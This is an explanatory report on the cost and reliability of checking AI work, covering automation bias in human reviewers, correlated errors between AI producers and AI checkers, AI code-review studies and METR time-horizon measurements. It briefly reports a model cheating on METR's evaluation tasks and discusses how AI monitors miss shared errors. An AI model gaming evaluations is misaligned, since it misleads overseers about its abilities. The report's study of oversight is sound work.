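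Johann Laux's *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) accepts that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives, but treats this as a problem of institutional design. Democracies limit officials' terms, make them give reasons and let courts review their decisions, rather than relying on them to be trustworthy. Laux proposes similar safeguards for the people who oversee AI. Oversight can also have purposes besides catching errors. A claimant may need an official who can hear an explanation the software can't consider, even if that official rarely spots mistakes unprompted.

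The experiments support Green's first claim for quick, repetitive approvals, but not for all oversight, since people who knew more about birds than the AI improved on it considerably. His claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because it depends on whether the agency would have bought the software without being able to cite a human reviewer. His demand for evidence is reasonable either way. The European Union's AI Act calls for overseers of high-risk systems to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness alone is weak protection if instructions don't prevent the bias, as Parasuraman and Manzey concluded.

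### Which remedies work

A firm can plant known errors among the AI's real outputs and tell reviewers afterwards whether they caught them. If one real output in 100 is wrong, adding ten planted errors to every 100 outputs raises the error rate reviewers see from 1 percent to 10 percent (11 in 110). If the miss rate then fell from 30 to 16 percent, as it did with greater frequency in the 2005 experiment, reviewers would miss about half as many real errors while reading 10 percent more outputs.

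The evidence suggests simply adding errors won't be enough. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues later tried, including slower responses, a second searcher and extra targets that appeared often. The only remedy that helped people find more of the rare targets was short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback, but it also increased false alarms. A firm might copy this by starting each shift with a short practice set full of errors.

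Planted errors are more clearly useful for measurement. A reviewer who approves 97 percent of outputs might be careful or careless, and the firm can tell which by counting how many planted errors the reviewer approves, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands. The planted errors need to resemble the AI's real errors, and the firm has to remove them before anyone uses the work.

Reviewers can also record their own judgment before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a research summary, reports that this reduces overreliance. In an experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) found that this and similar measures worked better than simple explanations, but people liked the most effective designs least. Recording a judgment first also requires the reviewer to do much of the task. That may be acceptable for a mammogram, which a specialist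 can read quickly, but for a 20-page brief it would remove most of the time saved by using AI.

People can defer to an AI even after making their own judgment. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reconsidered their initial ratings of mammograms after seeing an AI's output. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than themselves.

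AI explanations have mixed results. The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect, while their 2026 update found larger gains over people alone when the AI explained itself. *Trusting the Tool* suggests this may be because explanations reduce overreliance when they make checking the answer easier than solving the task, and can increase it otherwise. Fluent reasoning that is hard to check may only make a wrong answer more persuasive.

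People also monitor automation better if they sometimes do the task themselves. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes intermittently returning control to the operator as a well-understood way to prevent complacency. Programmers could occasionally write a change by hand, which would also help them keep the knowledge that good review requires.

Reviewing only an AI's uncertain outputs makes the work less tedious and errors less rare among the outputs reviewed. Suppose ten of an AI's 100 outputs are wrong, and the 20 it rates least certain include eight of the ten. If a reviewer reads only those 20 and catches 90 percent of the errors in them, an average of 2.8 errors remain, including the two she never saw. If she reads all 100 and catches 84 percent, the detection rate in the 2005 experiment for targets that appeared 10 percent of the time,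 1.6 remain. Reviewing only the 20 cuts the reading by four-fifths and lets through about one more error.

The best evidence for this approach comes from breast cancer screening. In the MASAI trial, which covered more than 100,000 women in Sweden, an AI scored the mammograms in one group for risk. A radiologist still read every mammogram in that group, and a second radiologist read the high-risk ones. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram. Radiologists in the AI group did 44 percent fewer readings and detected 29 percent more cancers. They could also see the AI's marks on suspicious images, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the sorting and how much from the marks.

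A firm that skips the confident cases depends much more on the AI being less confident when it is wrong. If the 20 least certain outputs contained only four of the ten errors, an average of 6.4 errors would get through with the same reviewer. Fabricated citations could be missed this way because the AI presents them as confidently as real ones.

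## AI systems as checkers of AI work

An AI reviewer doesn't tire after 50 approvals, and it costs little. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), having a second model review a short program added 12 to 25 cents to its cost. If a check at that price could replace the $60 one for the sales script, the break-even success rate would fall from 62 percent to about 2 percent. Checking would cost about as little as generating, and people's reading speed would no longer limit how much AI work they could use.

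This works only if the checker catches the mistakes the producer makes. If an AI gets ten of every 100 outputs wrong, a checker that misses 10 percent of those errors lets one through, like the careful human reviewer in the earlier example. A checker that misses 60 percent because it shares many of the producer's blind spots lets six through.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models fail together. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of cases that both get wrong is

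e₁e₂ + ρ√[e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)].

If the producer and the checker each err in 10 percent of cases, both are wrong in 1 percent of cases when their errors are independent (ρ = 0) and in 6 percent when the correlation ρ is about 0.56. Accuracy matters too, because two models can't both be wrong more often than the better one is. A checker that errs in only 1 percent of cases would let errors through in at most 1 percent of cases, however much it resembled the producer.

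### Do different models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another set of 14,042. When two of the 71 models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. For the 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Two models agreed more often on wrong answers if they came from the same company, or if both were accurate, even when they came from different companies.

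The researchers also used some of the models as judges, which marked other models' answers against their own. The judges overrated weaker models because they accepted any wrong answer that matched their own. The 60 percent figure applies only to questions that both models get wrong, so a judge that failed half of the questions the producer failed would miss about 30 percent of the producer's errors.

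Accurate models often agree because they are usually right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) therefore measured how much two models agree beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. Among 130 models, this similarity rose with accuracy, even between models from different developers. Models acting as judges also favoured models that resembled them. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama-3.1-70B did better on a multiple-choice version of the test.

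Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, the value that leaves six errors instead of one in the example above. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Some of this overlap may come from wrong reference answers in the test, since accurate judges would all disagree with them.

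Adding more AI judges helps less than it might seem, because they tend to be wrong on the same items. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones would. All nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. Human errors seem to be less correlated, at least in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between three AI forecasters, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

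### Does it help to use a different model?

Evidence is mixed on whether using a checker from another developer reduces shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families, reading each model's judgments from its internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another method, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

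A very different model may also be a much weaker one. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of only 0.07 between frontier models and small open-weight ones. Adding five small models to a panel of six frontier judges raised majority-vote accuracy from 90 to 91.5 percent. GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3 percent without the small models.

Xiang and colleagues tested whether it matters which model writes a program and which reviews it. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 problems, then reviewed their own programs and the other model's. The reviewer could rewrite a program but couldn't run it.

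| Writer | Correct without review | After review by Claude Opus 4.7 | After review by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed three and broke 13 that had worked. Reviewing its own programs improved them considerably, so a model can catch some of its own mistakes. Claude's reviews helped GPT-5.5 even more, but the pair cost 44 cents per problem, while Claude alone cost 23 cents and did slightly better. On these problems, giving the whole job to the stronger model made more sense than having it review the weaker model's work.

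Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in AI-written code and documents. One review by the model that wrote the material plus one by a different model found 56.7 percent of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7 percent. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

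Giving the checker new evidence may help more than changing the model. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI checkers decided whether to approve risky proposals. Drawing on independent sources changed the approval rate by 40.9 percentage points, while using different models changed it by 11.3. In code review, the extra evidence could be test results or a written statement of what the program should do. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that without such a statement, an AI reviewer can only check "the code against itself, not against intent".

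### How many defects do AI reviewers find?

The most encouraging results come from *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft. They collected bugs that people had found in 98 open-source projects and asked AI agents to review the changes that had introduced them. Claude Opus 5 identified the bug in its top five comments 71.9 percent of the time, up from 47.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 five months earlier.

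Claude Opus 5 found 79.6 percent of the bugs that people had caught before merging the code and 64.2 percent of those they had found only afterwards. The later bugs had already got past the projects' own reviewers, which suggests that AI review would add a lot to human review. On private company code, however, the models' performance dropped by up to 25.5 percent. Finding bugs there more often required knowledge of the wider project, and the models could not have seen the code in training.

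*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower figures. The best AI reviewers found about a third of 174 known defects and nearly half of the most serious ones. The strongest models tested were GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, which are older than Claude Opus 5, and the simplest setup showed the model only the code change. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, found 8.1 percent of the defects, even though 78 percent of its comments were useful. A team that judged it by how useful its comments were could badly overestimate how many defects it would catch.

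An AI reviewer can also catch nearly all faulty work by rejecting too much, including correct work. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), twelve current models reviewed correct and faulty versions of chip designs. All but one missed at most 3.5 percent of the faulty designs, but they rejected between 2 and 59 percent of the correct ones. At a 59 percent rejection rate, the producer would need about 2.4 times as many attempts to get each correct design accepted.

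False alarms also waste people's time. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that OpenAI let its code reviewer miss somewhat more bugs so that it would raise fewer false alarms. They reason that a comment is worth making only if its expected benefit exceeds the effort of checking it plus the expected harm from a false alarm. Suppose checking a comment takes 10 minutes, catching a real bug early saves an hour, and a false alarm wastes another 5 minutes. The reviewer should then make a comment only if the comment is at least 23 percent likely to be right.

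### How often do developers act on the comments?

The answer depends heavily on what counts as acting.

| Study | AI reviewer | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | 16 review tools | Developers adopted the suggested code | 16.6% |
| Lin and colleagues | CodeRabbit | Developers accepted the comment, among comments with replies | 36.4% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | OpenAI's Codex | The author changed the code | 52.7% |
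| Cynthia and colleagues | Copilot, Cursor and Codex | A person marked the comment as resolved or said they had dealt with it | 71% |

The lowest figure comes from *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), which covers 300 open-source projects. Developers in those projects adopted 56.5 percent of the suggestions from people. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* that developers rejected 56.3 percent of the comments they replied to. But they replied to only about 9 percent of CodeRabbit's comments, and people may be more likely to reply when they disagree.

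The highest figure, from *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), may be too high, because a developer can mark a comment as resolved without changing anything. The most common reasons developers gave for leaving a comment unresolved were that the suggestion was wrong or that the code was written that way on purpose. None of these figures measures how many comments were correct, since developers can ignore a real bug or accept a bad suggestion.

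### False confidence or a lasting advantage?

Catalini and colleagues argue that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence. In their model, the cost of checking is the lower of the human cost and the AI cost. The AI cost falls as computing power grows, so more and more work appears affordable to verify. But if the AI checking the work makes the same kinds of mistakes as the AI producing it, the real quality of the work can fall while the share recorded as verified stays the same. They make an exception for fields such as mathematical proof.

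Trębacz and colleagues are more optimistic, because one well-chosen case can show that a change is wrong, while writing a correct change may require a broad search. In their tests, the reviewer found a large share of known serious issues with a small fraction of the computing the writer used. *The End of Code Review* (2026) goes further and argues that AI agents can replace human review. However, some of its evidence comes from SWE-bench, which measures how well a model writes fixes, not reviews them.

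An AI reviewer's advantage is greatest for errors it would recognise if it looked in the right place. It is much smaller when the reviewer and the model that did the work have both misunderstood the task, because the reviewer would see nothing wrong. There is a hint of this problem in data from OpenAI, where the same underlying model writes and reviews code. Authors made a change after 46 percent of the reviewer's comments on fully AI-written pull requests, compared with 53 percent on human-written ones. The reviewer also found known bugs more reliably in human-written code. However, Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both, and the two kinds of pull request may differ in other ways.

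Much of the disagreement depends on an assumption that *Three Ceilings* (2026) states explicitly, that progress in AI removes a model's individual errors faster than those it shares with its checker. Suppose a model makes ten errors per 100 outputs. The checker misses the five shared errors and catches 90 percent of the others, leaving 5.5. Now suppose a new model makes half as many errors. If both kinds fall by half, 2.75 remain after checking. If only the individual errors disappear, all five shared errors remain and the checker catches nothing.

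To find out which case is closer to the truth, researchers would need to collect real errors by AI producers, identified without relying on another model's opinion. These could come from failures in use or from expert audits of a random sample of approved work. Researchers could then measure what share of the errors AI checkers miss, and repeat the test with each new generation of models. If the share stays level or falls, AI checking will remain useful as models improve. If it rises as fast as the producers' error rate falls, better models won't make the checked work any safer.

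Current evidence doesn't settle whether AI systems can reliably check AI work. In Yang and colleagues' test, the share of bugs that the best reviewer missed fell from 52 to 28 percent in five months, which supports the optimists. But the code changes in the test date back to 2015, so people wrote many of those bugs, and the test provides little evidence about errors that an AI writer and an AI reviewer share. The studies of shared errors support Catalini and colleagues, but they mostly use exam questions and short comparisons, where a checker can't run code or look anything up.

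Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial test for shared errors that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. They ask two models to judge a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, because one of the claims must be false. In the models' written answers, this test exposed 30 to 78 percent of shared errors. It can't expose the rest, in which both models accept the same false claim and reject its opposite.

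### What people still add

People know what they wanted, even if they didn't write it down. Only the online shop's owner can say whether she wanted free delivery on an order of exactly $50, no matter how many models approve the code. Similarly, in many of the suggestions that developers rejected, the reviewer had treated a deliberate choice as a mistake.

People also bring unwritten knowledge of a project, as the programmers in METR's first trial did. Zhong and colleagues found that more than 95 percent of AI code review comments suggested improvements or pointed out defects, while human reviewers also asked why the code was written as it was, discussed how to test it and taught each other about the project.

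A person and an AI can also correct each other. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes research from 2024 in which AI critics caught more bugs than people working without help, but also reported some that did not exist. People working with the critics reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the critics did alone. Pereira and colleagues likewise recommend using AI to assist human reviewers rather than letting it decide alone what a team merges.

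A model can't pay damages or lose a professional licence, so a person or firm has to answer for its work. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to compete on their ability to insure AI work, which would require them to know how often it is wrong. Agreement between two models doesn't measure that error rate. A firm could estimate it by having experts check a random sample of the work its AI reviewer has approved. If 12 of 200 sampled outputs were wrong, the estimated error rate for approved work would be 6 percent, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

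## Task length, checking costs and the 50 percent time horizon

AI systems fail more often on longer tasks, so the longest task worth giving them depends on how much effort checking takes. One way to estimate that length is to use METR's time horizon, which is based on how quickly success rates fall as software tasks get longer.

### How METR measures a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and paid skilled professionals to attempt most of them. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a few seconds. Working out from examples how to convert data between two formats, and writing a script to do it, takes about an hour. Making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. A task's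 length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average would.

An AI then attempts each task several times, and METR counts each attempt as a success or a failure. The researchers fit a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1/[1 + (t/h)^β].

Here p is the AI's success rate, t is the length of the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon, h, is the task length at which p is one half. The same curve gives an 80 percent horizon, which Kwa and colleagues found to be four to six times shorter. If it is five times shorter, β is about 0.86. An AI with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours would then succeed on 80 percent of 3.2-hour tasks and 23 percent of 64-hour tasks.

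The hours in a 16-hour horizon measure how much human labour a task would take, not how long the AI can work unattended. METR reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Doing many short tasks doesn't lengthen an AI's horizon, because METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

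The hours also depend on whose time METR measures. It pays people who are new to the project, as a freelancer or new employee would be. In a small test on METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the code's maintainers did, and the AI's success rate matched what you would expect from the contractors' times. If those ratios held generally, a task that takes a contractor 16 hours would take a maintainer between about 50 minutes and 3 hours.

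In a January 2026 note on METR's website, Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, adds that horizons differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work. They are similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an AI to read a computer screen.

### Measurements near the limit of the tasks

Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the figure literally, because METR has few very long tasks and often had to guess how long they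 would take a person.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks took people that long.

In June, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on some tasks. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. An employer whose check missed the cheating would have overestimated the model's horizon by a factor of at least 24.

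METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays MIT Technology Review's account that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models are weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful.

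Internal figures from AI companies also suggest that horizons on real work are shorter than the benchmark implies. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI reported that its agents complete 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The agents completed 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed three-quarters of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

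*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these internal figures with METR-style horizons estimated from a general index of AI ability. At 80 percent success, the estimated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's for the same models. The comparison relies on Naam's own reconstruction, and the companies' tasks are messier than METR's, so it doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. But it means a firm shouldn't plan around a benchmark horizon without trying the AI on its own work.

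### Is 50 percent useful?

Whether an employer would be right to reject a worker who fails half the time, and so to dismiss a 50 percent horizon, depends on the cost of checking the work. A simpler curve than METR's shows how.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI has a constant chance of failing for each minute of work the task would take a person. This would happen if a task were a long chain of steps and failing any one of them ruined the whole. The chance of success on a task of length T is then

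2^(−T/h),

so the 50 percent horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An AI with a 50 percent chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25 percent chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Suppose that attempts cost almost nothing and that checking costs a fraction f of doing the task by hand. The break-even success rate is then f, so using the AI pays if

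2^(−T/h) > f.

Taking logarithms to base 2 gives the longest task for which it pays:

T = h log₂(1/f).

If checking a task costs a tenth as much as doing it, AI is worth using on tasks up to 3.3 times as long as its 50 percent horizon. The limit falls to the horizon itself if checking costs half as much, and to 0.15 times the horizon if it costs 90 percent as much. For an AI with a 16-hour horizon, these limits are 53 hours, 16 hours and 2.4 hours. A 50 percent success rate is therefore useful whenever checking costs less than half as much as doing the work.

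The saving reaches zero at these lengths, so most of the benefit comes from shorter tasks. If the AI has a 16-hour horizon and checking takes 10 percent as long as doing the task, a person who tries the AI once and redoes failures by hand spends about 22 minutes on average on a 2-hour task, a saving of 82 percent. On a 16-hour task, the saving is 40 percent, or 6.4 hours. That is close to the most the AI can save on any task, because redoing failures takes up a larger share of the time on longer tasks. If checking takes half as long as doing the task, the AI can save at most about 1.7 hours, on tasks of around 7 hours.

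The limits are only as accurate as the horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, finds that a systematic error in METR's human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The 53-hour limit could then be anywhere from 23 to 122 hours. Counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time is much less sensitive, changing by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

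A firm whose own experts would otherwise do the work should compare checking time with the hours those experts would need, not a contractor's hours. Suppose a task takes a contractor 16 hours and checking the AI's version takes an hour and a half, less than 10 percent as long. If one of the firm's maintainers could do the same task in 3 hours, checking takes half as long as doing it, unless the maintainer also checks faster.

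### Which curve fits the data

In 2025, Ord judged that the half-life curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, and he preferred it because it was simpler. He changed his mind in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, describes a new analysis that used the Weibull curve, which adds a number k to the half-life formula:

2^(−(T/h)^k).

When k is 1, the Weibull curve is the same as the half-life curve. With a smaller k, success falls more slowly on tasks longer than the horizon, but the AI fails more often on short ones. The estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. METR's logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull.

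The table applies all three to an AI with a 16-hour horizon. It includes the 27 percent checking cost from GDPval, though GDPval's tasks come from many occupations and METR's come mostly from software.

| Condition | Half-life curve | Weibull curve (k = 0.6) | METR's curve (β = 0.86) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking costs 10% as much as doing | 53 hours | 118 hours | 205 hours |
| Checking costs 27% as much | 30 hours | 46 hours | 51 hours |
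| Checking costs 50% as much | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| Checking costs 90% as much | 2.4 hours | 42 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Task needs 98% success | 28 minutes | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |

The curves agree at 50 percent because each has to pass through that point. The better-fitting ones make cheap checks more valuable and expensive checks less valuable. Almost none of METR's original tasks are long enough to test the figures in the top row, so the difference between 53 and 205 hours comes mostly from the curves' assumptions.

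OpenAI's internal results are also evidence against a constant half-life. Naam's comparison implies that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon on its own research tasks was about 12 minutes. A constant half-life would then give a success rate of about 4 percent on three-hour tasks, but OpenAI reported 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours. The two figures may cover somewhat different work, but the gap is very large.

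A smooth curve may be wrong in other ways. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, and it predicted success better than METR's method. Tasks of 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks of 2 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Going from a 30-minute horizon to a 5-hour one is therefore a bigger improvement than going from 3 minutes to 30. Some newer models did better on tasks of 8 to 16 hours than on tasks of 2 to 4 hours, according to a comment in the forum discussion *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed*.

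Ord takes the values of k below 1 to mean that an AI becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the curve can't establish this, because tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose an AI has a half-life of 1 hour on half of its tasks and 10 hours on the rest. Across all the tasks, 28 percent of attempts fail in the first hour, but 7 percent of those still running fail in the tenth. The risk is constant within each task, but it appears to fall because most attempts on the hard tasks have failed by then, leaving mainly attempts on the easy ones.

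Zhao also tested whether the early part of a long task is as easy as a short task by itself. Any reading of the curve as a risk that builds up over time assumes that it is. In four experiments with two open models, asking for twice as many steps reduced accuracy on the steps both versions shared. Much of the effect came from the longer lists the model had to read. A 16-hour task may therefore be harder than two 8-hour tasks in a row, even if the work is the same.

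None of this changes the break-even length for a firm that tries the AI once, because that depends only on the average success rate at each length. It matters more for retries, because if success varies between tasks because the AI can't do some of them, as METR's repeated runs of GPT-5 suggest, further attempts at long tasks will often fail too.

### Do longer tasks cost relatively more to check?

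The calculation so far has treated f as fixed, but checking may take a smaller or larger share of the work as tasks get longer.

Checking takes a smaller share of the time when the task has one result that someone can test. A faster trading program might take a day to write and a few minutes to time, and a project ten times as large might take no longer to time. Formal proofs are the extreme case, because a person may need to read only the statement, which can be a few lines long even when the proof runs to millions. An AI can also run such a test itself and fix what fails, which is how Redwood Research explained the much longer time horizons it found on easily checked software tasks.

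Checking takes a larger share of the work when the parts of a task interact. A reviewer of a new payments system has to understand each part and also check that the parts work together, such as the code for refunds and the code for taxes. Doubling the number of parts can roughly quadruple the number of pairs to check. Failures also become harder to see. A poor choice of database may pass every test until a later feature depends on it, and the reviewer then has to trace the problem back through everything built on top of it.

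The table uses an invented example in which each hour of work adds one part and success follows the half-life curve. Checking takes one hour regardless of task length in the first row, a tenth of the time needed to do the task in the second, and 6 minutes per part plus 1 minute for each pair of parts in the last.

| Checking time | Longest worthwhile task with a 16-hour horizon | With a 32-hour horizon |
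|---|---|---|
| One hour at any length | 108 hours | 256 hours |
| 10% of doing time | 53 hours | 106 hours |
| 6 minutes per part, 1 minute per pair | 26 hours | 39 hours |

If pairs take even a minute each, the longest worthwhile task is half as long as with proportional checking, and doubling the AI's time horizon makes it only 50 percent longer. With a single end test, doubling the horizon more than doubles the length of the longest worthwhile task. The one-hour test also sets a minimum task length, because it takes more time than it saves on tasks of about an hour or less.

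When a check misses some errors, the outputs it accepts also become less trustworthy as tasks get longer. If a check passes every correct output and 10 percent of wrong ones, the half-life curve implies that 9 percent of accepted outputs are wrong for tasks at the 50 percent horizon, and 47 percent for tasks 3.3 times as long. The 53-hour limit in the first example therefore holds only if the check is very accurate as well as cheap.

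Existing measurements don't show whether f usually rises or falls as tasks get longer. On GDPval's tasks, which averaged almost seven hours, review took 27 percent as long as doing the work. In METR's first trial, where tasks took about two hours, it took about 11 percent as long, not counting testing. In the chest X-ray example, where each task takes minutes, it took an estimated 62 percent as long. The shortest tasks had the highest share, but the three figures come from very different kinds of work, so we can't learn much about the effect of task length by comparing them.

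According to Kwa's note, researchers could settle the question by recording how long people spend instructing an AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves, for tasks of different lengths and AI systems with different time horizons. He suggests using screen recordings or logs from a programming tool such as Cursor. METR's first trial collected a small set of screen recordings.

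METR's own evaluations are an informal example of how checking an AI's work can take longer than running the AI. About 1,000 attempts by a model should in theory take around a day, but an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, partly because of technical faults and partly because several people have to review any run that might involve cheating.

### Tasks that need 98 percent or more

Kwa warns that people can't necessarily delegate every task shorter than an AI's 50 percent time horizon. Some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98 percent of the time, because mistakes have serious consequences and the output is hard to check.

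If nobody checks the AI's work, using it saves H, the cost of doing the task, but leads to a loss L whenever the AI is wrong. Using it is worthwhile only if p, the probability that it is right, is greater than 1 − H/L. A 98 percent requirement therefore corresponds to a mistake that costs 50 times as much as doing the task, such as a $5,000 error in the $100 sales script.

On the half-life curve, a model with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours succeeds more than 98 percent of the time only on tasks shorter than 28 minutes, or 0.03 times its horizon. Raising that limit to 16 hours would require a horizon 34 times as long, which would take about three years if horizons doubled every seven months. A check that accepts every correct output and catches 98 percent of the wrong ones would provide the same reliability on 16-hour tasks immediately, since only about 2 percent of the accepted outputs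 would be wrong. The user would still have to pay for the check and the failed attempts.

Longer horizons may also save less labour than they seem to. Kwa points out that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work people can automate. Even if a better AI needs help half as often, it will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention takes longer. If ten 20-minute interventions become five 30-minute ones, the total falls from 200 minutes to 150, but if the five take 40 minutes each, the total stays at 200.

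Nobody can yet measure a 99 percent horizon with METR's tasks. Kwa estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, more than METR's whole 228-task suite. Almost all of the tasks would also need to work correctly. If 2 percent were broken, even a perfect AI would score 98 percent, and its estimated 99 percent horizon would be zero.

Extending the fitted curve doesn't solve this. Ord reports that the Weibull curve puts the 99 percent horizon at one-twentieth of the length that METR's curve gives, although the two fit the existing data almost equally well. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow about as fast as its 50 and 80 percent horizons, because those two have grown at similar rates. But Kwa notes that they aren't fully independent, since METR calculates both from the same two-parameter curve. If an AI improves only at very hard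 tasks, the fitted curve can become flatter, which lowers the AI's estimated 80 percent horizon even if it does no worse on easy tasks.

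## Where to place the checks in a long piece of work

Because AI systems fail more often on longer tasks, it may help to check a long piece of work before it is finished. Suppose an AI prepares a monthly sales report in ten steps, each using the result of the one before. Someone could check every step and repeat only the ones that contain mistakes, or check only the finished report and start over if it is wrong.

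### Every step or only the end

Suppose each step costs 1 to attempt and 2 to check, the finished report costs 8 to check, and the checks never err. If the AI succeeds at each step with probability q, checking every step costs

10 × (1 + 2)/q = 30/q.

Checking only the end costs

(10 + 8)/q¹⁰,

because all ten steps have to succeed in the same attempt. At 90 percent success per step, the whole report comes out right only 35 percent of the time, so checking the end costs about 52 and checking every step costs 33. At 99 percent, the report comes out right 90 percent of the time, and the costs are 20 and 30. The two plans cost the same at about 94.5 percent.

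A compromise is to check after the fifth and tenth steps. The table assumes that checking five steps at once costs 5.

| Success rate per step | Check every step | Check after steps 5 and 10 | Check only the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33 | 34 | 52 |
| 95% | 32 | 26 | 30 |
| 99% | 30 | 21 | 20 |

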